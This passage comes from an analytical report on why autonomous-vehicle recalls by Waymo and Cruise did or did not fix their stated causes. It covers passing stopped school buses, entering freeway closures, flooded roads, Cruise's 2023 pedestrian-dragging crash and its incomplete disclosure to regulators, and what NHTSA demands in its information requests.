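| The stated cause was wrong | Shows some other cause | Car still passes the bus |
| The fix did not remove the stated cause | Shows the stated cause again | Car still passes the bus |
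| A second cause was there all along | Shows the second cause | Car stays stopped |
| The new software introduced a cause | Shows the new cause | Car stays stopped |

Running the old software on an event from after the fix would help show whether a second cause is old or new. If the old software also passes the bus, the cause was probably there before the fix.

Even when incidents stop after a fix, the company may have been wrong about the cause. A company that keeps its cars off freeways will stop having freeway incidents, whatever caused the earlier ones. If it makes several changes at once, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, outsiders don't know which one mattered.

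Showing that a rare behavior has stopped also takes a lot of driving. If cars illegally pass one stopped bus in 200, a fleet with no improvement at all has a 61% chance of getting through its next 100 encounters without a violation. Its chance of getting through 600 is only 5%, so a clean record of that length starts to suggest that the fix worked. The number of encounters therefore matters as much as the number of violations, and it is one of the figures NHTSA requested from Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

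### From a hidden sign to a wrong prediction

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. The bus's red lights were flashing, its stop arm was out on the left, and its crossing control arm, which keeps children from walking too close to the bumper, was out in front. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and drove down the bus's left side past the stop arm.

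NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on October 17 after finding a media report of the event. Waymo's first public explanation appears in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign "were not visible" and had kept a safe distance from the children. The company said it had already made improvements and would make more in its next software release.

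This explanation, which concerns what the car could detect, fits the start of the maneuver because a stop arm on the left of a bus is hard to see from the right. It is much less convincing for the end, when the car drove past the extended arm, and it doesn't explain why the car stopped and then set off again.

That November, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) reported that Waymo's co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana had called the event an "edge case". But NHTSA had already considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, given that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

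On December 10, Waymo gave a different account in the recall filing that NHTSA published. Its software already had a feature that keeps cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of August 20, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the driving system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes determined that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. In the filing's words, it then "reasoned that it should proceed", and it drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out.

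Although the word "reasoned" suggests deliberate thought, it could equally describe software that scored moving slightly higher than waiting. Waymo did not explain which part of the system made the choice. The stated cause is still unusually useful because it includes a software change, an intermediate judgment and the resulting action, each of which could leave a trace in a log.

The timing also supports this explanation. Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, soon after the release spread through the fleet. A new school year had also begun, so the cars were encountering more school buses than in summer, but they had encountered them in earlier school years too.

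Waymo's filing gives the same date but does not name Atlanta, and it may not describe the same event. Waymo wrote that the car in its first known event slowed to 5 mph and that its own monitoring found the event. NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car stopped, and the agency learned of it from the media. If both describe one event, Waymo's explanation changed from visibility to prediction in about seven weeks. The two explanations could be compatible, since a car that had not detected the stop signals might be more likely to judge that it was in the way. If these were two different events, Waymo's only public explanation for Atlanta is still the one about visibility.

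Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* asks whether the behavior was an old defect that Waymo had missed or a new one. Waymo says in the filing that the behavior was new, though the feature was old. Koopman points out that if a software update can introduce such a fault, millions of safe miles with earlier software are weaker evidence about how the current software will drive, and someone has to explain how the fault got through testing.

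### The remedy and the count in Austin

Waymo's update gave staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out priority over getting out of the bus's way. The company installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, before deciding on a recall. Waymo did not say it had corrected the predictions themselves, so the software might still wrongly predict that a car was blocking a bus but no longer move the car in response. The same release included other improvements for school buses, so even complete success would not have shown that the priority rule was responsible.

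Waymo attributed 12 citations to the behavior, all from between September 25 and November 14. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cites 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Both figures can be correct, because a camera can record an incident that never leads to a citation, and Waymo's 12 may include citations from other cities. But it is unclear from these figures whether the stated cause explains all 19 incidents. Any that happened before the August release would need another explanation.

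The district had already lost confidence in Waymo's fixes. It wrote in its letter, quoted by Government Technology, that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the district counted at least five violations after Waymo told it that a fix was in place.

Those five incidents do not show that Waymo had misidentified the cause. NHTSA knew of the letter by November 24, only a week after the last car received the update, so some of the incidents could have happened during the rollout, when part of the fleet still had the old software. An investigator would need the software version on each car to tell which ones happened after the update. The district's complaint was still fair, since Waymo had told it the problem was fixed.

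In December, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo's Safety Board had reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Koopman disputes the comparison and roughly calculates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

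Either estimate could be right, depending on how many stopped buses the cars encountered. But even if the cars pass buses less often than people do, they could still be passing them because of the problem Waymo said it had fixed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the fix worked.

### A different route past the bus

Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put Austin's count at 20 on January 6. Six days later, a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to the car's query about whether a school bus had active signals. Waymo had finished installing the remedy eight weeks earlier, so a delayed rollout cannot explain this incident.

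The details NTSB has published do not resemble the cause described in the recall filing. The car was traveling in the opposite direction from the bus, in a different lane, on a dry road in daylight, and was the first vehicle to stop. Nothing in the preliminary facts suggests that the ADS determined the car was impeding the bus, and the car would hardly have been in the way from that position.

The new priority rule might not have helped here. It keeps a car stopped for a school bus only once the car has established that the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. If the car accepted the agent's "No" as the answer to that question, the rule no longer applied. Waymo could have been entirely right about what caused its 12 citations, and its fix could still have failed to prevent a violation that followed from an agent's wrong answer.

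The event more closely matches Waymo's October explanation. In both accounts, the car lacked reliable information about the bus's signals, though in Austin it was facing a bus with strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. The most important question about that morning is probably why the ADS needed to ask at all. The log should show whether the ADS had detected the lights and arms, and with what confidence.

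Other traffic may have made the scene harder to interpret. Three vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it after the Waymo car stopped, and a fourth passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right before the agent replied. A fifth followed the Waymo car past the bus. A row of passing vehicles could lead a person watching remotely, or a model trained on human driving, to treat the bus as not loading. NTSB has not said whether this traffic affected the agent or the software.

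The NTSB is investigating the event, along with similar ones in Austin, as case HWY26FH007, and has not determined a probable cause. One of the others, on January 14, involved a bus on a special-needs route. Koopman counted two failed fixes by the time the board opened its case.

### Most incidents came after the remedy

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. The Straits Times reported that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA also wants to find the causes of these later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

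The remedy may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy was complete. Nearly a year then passed before the query, with schools in session for about nine months of it. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the two months before and 30 in the nine months after, most would have come after the remedy, but the rate would have fallen from ten a month to about three. If the fleet was also driving more miles, the improvement per mile would be larger.

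The finding shows that the behavior continued after the remedy, so either the stated cause was incomplete or the remedy did not fully remove it. The remedy may still have helped. The January 12 event suggests that the stated cause was incomplete, at least in that case.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is meaningful evidence for Austin, where cameras on the buses make violations hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence for places like Atlanta, where Koopman notes that reports depend on someone seeing the car. The period also includes the summer vacation, and not every violation leads to a citation, as Waymo's first known event shows.

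The reply also suggests that citations continued until about March, roughly four months after the remedy. If they then stopped, a later change by Waymo may have worked better than the recall. Waymo did not identify that change in its statement, so outsiders cannot tell which cause the change addressed.

### Freeway work zones and an "and/or"

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. At the launch, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Construction and police activity both caused problems within a year.

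The first known events in the recall were in Phoenix, where one car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how its operation tracked and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked the closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles.

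The May events don't show that Waymo misunderstood the April ones. The Phoenix cars missed signs at a ramp, while the Bay Area cars passed between cones from the next lane. Better information about planned ramp closures would not necessarily stop a car already on the freeway from moving into a closed lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars wrongly put avoiding other hazards first "and/or" did not recognize the work zone. These are very different failures, because in the first the ADS may have correctly identified the work zone but treated something else, perhaps a truck drifting toward the car, as more urgent.

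A log could help explain why a car entered a closed lane. If the intermediate outputs contain no work zone, the automated driving system probably failed to recognize it. If they contain both a work zone and another hazard, a test with that hazard removed could show whether the car entered the lane because of it. Waymo had seven such cars to examine from a single day.

The "and/or" in Waymo's explanation makes it almost impossible to refute, because nearly any car that drives into a work zone fits at least one of the two descriptions. The wording may still be justified, since some cars might have failed in one way and some in the other, or a car might have recognized the zone too late and then given it too little weight. The earlier version of the filing, which NHTSA received on June 17, has the same wording. Waymo then finished and installed the remedy, but the amended version of July 2 still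 does not give the number of cars that failed in each way.

The remedy covered both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and made remote agents better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Combining these measures is sensible engineering, because the later ones protect people when the earlier ones fail, but it also means that a drop in incidents could not be traced to one cause.

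According to the filing, Waymo began installing the software on June 16, began to resume freeway operations on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. Press reports put the return about a month later. *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported it on July 29, and *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on July 30 that Bay Area freeway trips would return within days. The filing is the better source for when operations began to resume, though public rides may have returned later in some places.

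### The November events

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers hold back all the traffic behind them. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the car moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

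The cars failed a direct test of the June remedy on US 101, when they again drove into the kind of place that the new software should have recognized and avoided. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether the cars missed the closure or detected it but prioritized something else. Waymo's "and/or" left the same uncertainty in June.

The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Accounts of the I-280 event don't mention construction. If there was none, the improvement would not have applied, and the event isn't evidence for or against Waymo's explanation of the earlier ones. It does show that Waymo had fixed only a narrow case of the broader problem of how to respond when people close part of a freeway.

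Waymo counted eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, it narrowed its operating limits to reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French version of a Reuters report. The new limits could work only by keeping cars away from closures, whatever had caused the software to fail, so the three events show that some cars were still exposed.

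There were 13 events in 38 days of spring, before the June remedy, and 11 in 40 days of fall, after it. These totals don't allow a fair comparison of rates, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had added freeway service in Miami and Austin by the fall. The events are also not independent. All 13 spring events happened on three dates. Waymo's cars share software, so if one car misreads a closure, every Waymo car that follows may do the same until someone intervenes. The same badly marked lane could therefore produce seven events or none, depending on how busy the evening is. A better measure would be the share of freeway closures encountered by the fleet that at least one car entered.

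On November 11, without waiting for an explanation, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, in the agency's view, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions taken after May. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued tests with specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

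To have the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Explaining the cause would not be enough on its own, which seems reasonable after two rounds of fixes in one year. Waymo would still need to identify the right cause to build a lasting fix, and cars that passed a set of test closures might not be able to handle an unfamiliar one.

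Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV called them recurring. Both descriptions can be true, because a situation one car would encounter once in several years may come up every week in a fleet of thousands.

On November 19, Waymo filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of its ADS. The June recall covered only the fifth. If some of the cars in the fall events had the newer system, their failures might be weak evidence about the June remedy. Waymo attributes the events to "unusual circumstances" in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, which is vaguer than its explanation in June. Rivers reported that as of November 30, Waymo still had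 no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

### Flooded roads and a blank field

The flood recall began with an incident on April 20, 2026, involving an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". Detection apparently worked, but driving on was the wrong response. Waymo does not explain why the car drove on. The software may have underestimated the depth, or it may have had no rule requiring a stop.

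That same day, while it worked on a final remedy, Waymo limited when and where all 3,791 recalled vehicles could drive if higher-speed roads were likely to flood. In May it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, as SFist (2026) reported about two weeks after the recall. As with the freeway limits in November, the new incidents are better evidence of how well Waymo can keep its cars away from a hazard than of why the software drove into it.

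The "Description of the cause" field on the federal recall form is blank in all three filings, for school buses, floods and work zones. Waymo's explanations of the school-bus and work-zone events come from the defect description and the chronology. The flood filing gives no cause anywhere, only an account of what the car did.

NHTSA does not seem to have objected to the empty cause fields when it acknowledged the two 2026 recalls. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) requires Waymo to submit an amended report because the description of the remedy was missing, but does not mention the cause field. Neither does its letter about the work-zone recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The agency can ask for causes in a separate investigation, but anyone who relies on the recall form has to infer them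 from the other fields, if they can.

The specific account in the other recall that Waymo filed on November 19 makes it easier to tell whether the fix worked. The recall followed a collision on May 8 in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6. If an updated car drives off while a passing truck hides the officer, the fix has failed, but if it drives off with the officer in plain view, it has a problem that Waymo has not yet described.

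## What went wrong when Cruise let a crash video speak for itself?

In Waymo's recalls, people knew what the cars had done and argued about why, but officials at two agencies left briefings on a Cruise crash without knowing that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise was a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars hit the pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise had video of the whole event and tried to show it to the officials the next morning, but nobody at the briefings told them about the dragging.

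Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. The reports are unusually detailed, but Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Market Street with no one inside, and a Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars entered the intersection. A woman then started across the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She got through the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the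 Nissan's driver fled.

Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her. The figures are Exponent's, except for the first two speeds, which come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
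| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software starts to brake and steer | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

### Why the car drove on

The software tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. As she tumbled, it repeatedly lost and regained track of her, and it last labeled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car braked because the software detected something it could not identify in the road ahead.

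The software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. In this case, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is. A side impact triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane. The software determined the side from the object's tracked position just before contact. By then, the woman was so close that the car's lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

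Even so, the car should have stayed put, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Based on its description, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

Cruise's software was wrong about where the woman was. It also failed to recognize her as a person, but that did not affect its choice to pull over, because after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. Classification therefore mattered less here than in Uber's Tempe crash.

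The car also stopped for the wrong reason. The woman trapped underneath was resisting its motion, which made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car. It never detected that someone was there, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over, so she could have been dragged much farther.

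### Could the car have avoided her?

Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which seems inconsistent with its own figures. It calculated that the car could have stopped before reaching her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react, a long time for a computer. Exponent assumed that human drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time.

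Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not what might happen if they hit each other.

Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. Koopman gives it much more weight, arguing that a pedestrian stuck in traffic a few feet away was already a warning, and that software should not "forget" someone whom another car has just hit.

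Unlike Exponent, Koopman also criticizes the Cruise car for more than doubling its speed while the woman was crossing in front of it. The software had predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take "any other action" needed to protect them. Whether the car violated the law is debatable, since she cleared the lane before it got there, but a slower car would have had more time to respond to what happened next.

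Koopman has a weaker case that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. She landed exactly at Exponent's deadline for braking, so the software would have had to detect her and brake instantly. It took about half a second. A faster response would have made the impact less severe but probably would not have prevented it.

Koopman's best argument is that the car should have waited for Cruise's remote assistance staff before moving a second time. It had just hit something it could not identify, yet it set off again after a twentieth of a second. The staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Fixing the map would not answer this criticism, because every map has some errors. Waiting would sometimes block traffic, and Koopman suspects that complaints about stranded robotaxis had pushed Cruise toward moving its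 cars quickly.

Koopman also points out that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It excuses the first impact partly because a human could not have reacted fast enough, although the industry says its cars react faster than humans. For the second movement, the comparison with a human counts against Cruise, because Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have realized they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

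### What Cruise knew by morning

Some people working for Cruise had evidence of the dragging within minutes. According to interview notes, one remote worker saw the woman flung onto the hood and heard bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the street. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that this information reached Cruise's executives that night.

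The executives had a 14-second clip that ended before the second movement. It did show that the Nissan had hit the woman first, which early news stories had left out. Correcting those stories soon became the company's main concern.

At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in a company chat channel that the car had moved another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was underneath at the time, and Wood said he believed so. A 45-second video from nine cameras showing the dragging had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28. By then, over 100 people were in a meeting that covered the second movement. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

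According to Luu's notes on the investigation, which transcribe many of the staff's messages, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded to the news that the car had moved by suggesting that Cruise simulate what one of its cars would have done in the Nissan's position. He thought this "might be quite powerful". It was a reasonable way to assess the Nissan's driver, but it could not explain why Cruise's own car had moved.

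The leaders also decided not to change what they were telling the press. Staff kept showing reporters a slowed-down version of the 14-second clip and saying that the Cruise car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The clip stopped at about the moment of impact, so reporters couldn't tell from it that the statement was wrong. The communications team had believed the statement when it drafted it just after midnight. Its senior members knew it was wrong by the end of the 6:45 meeting, but the team kept using it well into the afternoon.

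### One video, six audiences

Cruise briefed five sets of officials on October 3, as well as the press.

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | The clip that ended at the impact | Several outlets reported that the car had stopped at once |
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | An adviser noticed the car move again, according to Cruise, but did not ask about dragging |
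| NHTSA | The full video, which froze and blacked out | It received the file that afternoon and found the dragging |
| DMV and highway patrol | Probably the full video, with glitches | The DMV received the file on October 13 |
| City transit, police and fire officials | The full video, without problems | They saw the car move and asked about it |
| Public Utilities Commission | Nothing, because the briefing was a phone call | It received the file on October 19 |

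Before the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's team discussed the second movement. According to the meeting notes, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, called it the "biggest issue". Wood was ready to explain that the impact had triggered a collision response and that the car was designed to pull over. But the plan was to let the "video speak for itself" and wait for questions.

Wood was working from home, and his internet connection kept interrupting the video. At least two participants recalled that he once stopped it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody asked why the car had moved, so Cruise's team didn't explain it and marked that item "Not discussed" in its notes.

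The DMV briefing an hour later followed the same plan. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, attended and later said he did not yet know about the dragging. Fenrick did know, and in a message afterward, which Luu transcribes, she told a colleague her "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in" that the car had moved after rolling over the pedestrian. Cruise did not call the DMV back to explain.

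At the afternoon meeting with city officials, Wood again played the video without mentioning the dragging, but this time it ran smoothly, and he replayed it as many as six times. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Two Cruise employees who were seeing the video for the first time also noticed the car move again, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning".

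So people who saw the video properly could see the car move a second time, but the dragging was easier to miss. One of those two employees saw the car move again but not the dragging, and the vice president who helped brief the mayor's office said the same of her first viewing. The dragging appeared in one of nine frames, with no sound. Several Cruise participants said some DMV officials may also have missed the end because they looked away after the Nissan hit the woman.

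More footage did not necessarily help. When the DMV asked for a longer recording, Wood put together about nine minutes of video from six cameras. He left out the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. A DMV official immediately asked where the nine-camera view was, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day.

### What a working video would not have fixed

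A better internet connection might have fixed the NHTSA briefing, but the clip shown to reporters ended too soon. The full video would have corrected the claim about a complete stop without explaining to reporters why the car moved. None of the nine cameras could show that the software had recorded a side impact or that the map was wrong, so finding that out required the log and someone who could interpret it.

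Cruise could have told officials what had happened without that analysis. Before 7 a.m., its staff knew enough to say that the car had stopped and then driven about 20 feet with the woman underneath. If they had said so, officials would have known this even if a connection problem disrupted the video, and they would have known what to look for in it.

The focus on the Nissan helps explain why nobody said it. Cruise was right that the Nissan's driver had caused the first collision, and right to correct the news stories. But that driver had nothing to do with the Cruise car's decision to pull over, which was what regulators most needed to understand.

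Cruise's written reports had the same omission, which a bad connection could not explain. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's first report, filed that afternoon, and its 10-day report both left out the second movement. The paralegal who drafted the first report said he did not know about the dragging. Koopman points out, however, that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved the draft. Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, had called the movement the biggest issue that same morning.

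On October 19, Cruise told the Public Utilities Commission in writing that the car had tried to reach a "minimal risk condition," the industry's term for a stable stop, by pulling out of its lane. The term sounds reassuring, and Cruise did not add that a woman was under the car at the time, though the accompanying video showed this.

### Did Cruise mean to hide the dragging?

The California DMV (2023) said in its suspension order that the footage it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. Bloomberg News reported that the DMV learned of the movement from NHTSA. Cruise replied that it had shown DMV officials the full video several times.

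Quinn Emanuel thought it likely that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to. But a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive, and one Cruise employee at the briefing remembered it as the DMV did. The firm also found that the evidence "does not establish" that employees intended to mislead regulators.

This finding is compatible with the DMV's main charge that Cruise failed to disclose the movement. Quinn Emanuel agreed that Cruise had not pointed it out, and called the dispute over the video "beside the point" because Cruise should have described the dragging in every meeting.

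There is evidence that Cruise acted in good faith. It sent NHTSA the full video within hours and answered the city officials' questions, which would be odd if it were trying to hide what happened. The evidence against good faith includes Fenrick's message, secondhand accounts of staff saying they had been lucky that the DMV did not notice, and the false account that Cruise kept giving reporters. Quinn Emanuel based its conclusion only on evidence it had reviewed by January 2024, and a lack of proof of intent does not prove innocence. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

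In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, an admission that went beyond Quinn Emanuel's findings. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deal that deferred prosecution.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The agency cited both the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Within days, Cruise paused driverless service in every city. In November, it recalled 950 driving systems and finally explained in writing that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still.

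Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case over incomplete information and misleading public comments. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, according to Chapman (2024), *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash that led*. NHTSA based the penalty on several incomplete crash reports, including the two that left out the dragging.

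In December 2024, GM announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition, so the crash may not have been the only reason. Cruise's driverless cars had not carried paying passengers since the suspension.

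## What do regulators ask for, and how much does the public see?

After the Cruise crash, officials had to notice from a video what the car had done and then think to ask why. In its letters to Waymo, by contrast, NHTSA specifies when the video must begin and end and what the drawings must include, and it requires Waymo to explain the car's decision in words. The public has seen hardly any of Waymo's answers.

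### What NHTSA asked about the school buses

On December 3, 2025, a week before Waymo filed its school bus recall, NHTSA sent the company 12 requests about cars passing stopped school buses. Request 8 lists the evidence that Waymo had to supply for each incident:

- All video recorded by or of the car, from 30 seconds before contact until the crash is over. If there was no crash, the video must run from 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it.
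- All video of any remote assistance during that time.
- A composite rendering that shows the other road users and any signs or signals on video, in step with the ADS's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, their speeds, and the car's speed and acceleration.
- A "brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the collision or possible violation.
- Further renderings of "perception, planning, or other elements" that influenced the decision, if the rest does not make the behavior fully interpretable.

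NHTSA counts anything relevant to safety after the impact as part of the crash, including how the car comes to rest. The clip that Cruise showed reporters ended at about the moment of impact, which would have been much too early under the rule about when the video ends.

The standard rendering must show a school bus's signals on video and the car's planned path, but it need not show whether the ADS detected those signals. A viewer could see red lights flashing and the planned path extending past the bus without learning whether the ADS missed the lights or detected them and planned to pass the bus anyway.

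That information belongs in the further renderings, for which NHTSA relies on Waymo to decide whether the behavior is already interpretable and which elements influenced it. Waymo's engineers must already know the cause to choose the right views. If they are wrong, their renderings may make the wrong explanation look convincing. NHTSA also did not ask whether the drawings show outputs the car logged on the road or outputs Waymo computed afterward.

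Other requests go further into causes. In request 6, NHTSA asks for the causal and contributing factors in each incident, along with the evidence for them. In request 12, it asks about the behavior in general, including its failure modes (the ways something fails) and failure mechanisms (the processes that make it fail). In Waymo's recall account, the failure mode is driving off while the bus's stop arm is still out, and the mechanism is wrongly judging that the car is in the bus's way.

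Request 9 may be the most useful. It covers every test, simulation and analysis Waymo has run or is planning on the subject, along with the measures used, the results and all documents, including drafts. A company that had re-run an incident ten times could not satisfy this request by sending only the run that looked best. But the request covers only the simulations Waymo chose to run. NHTSA did not ask it to re-run any scene with changes the agency had picked, which would be a much harder test of the stated cause.

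None of the 12 requests in NHTSA's letter mentions the car's log. But the letter defines "document" broadly enough to include databases and electronic recordings, and request 7 covers all documents related to each complaint or report, so NHTSA could argue that it had asked for the logs. It would probably still need Waymo's tools and engineers to interpret them.

Waymo had until January 20, 2026, to reply. A company that does not answer completely, accurately and on time can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, and a single continuing violation would take nearly 14 years to reach it. NHTSA can also ask a court to order a reply. The penalty for inaccuracy discourages Waymo from inventing a cause, but it may also encourage vague wording, such as the "and/or" in the June work-zone recall.

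### How the questions have changed

NHTSA had been using much of this wording for 18 months. Its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) asked for the same videos, renderings and "brief explanation" for 31 incidents, which included collisions with gates and parked cars. The 2025 letter refers to requests 6a and 6b where it should refer to 8a and 8b, which suggests that NHTSA was adapting a template.

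Three weeks later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) added questions about causes, simulations and failure mechanisms. The behaviors it listed included driving in construction zones without authorization and failing to follow the instructions of people directing traffic. Waymo issued recalls over both in 2026.

The newer letters mostly add detail about exposure, remote assistance and complaints from outsiders.

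| Topic | 2024 letters | December 2025, school buses | 2026, Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles driven, by month and place | Encounters with stopped school buses | Trips through school zones; pickups and drop-offs there |
| Remote assistance | Video of it; how Waymo designs the interface | Also when the car asked for help, and the criteria for letting it proceed | Also where the help came from, and any delay |
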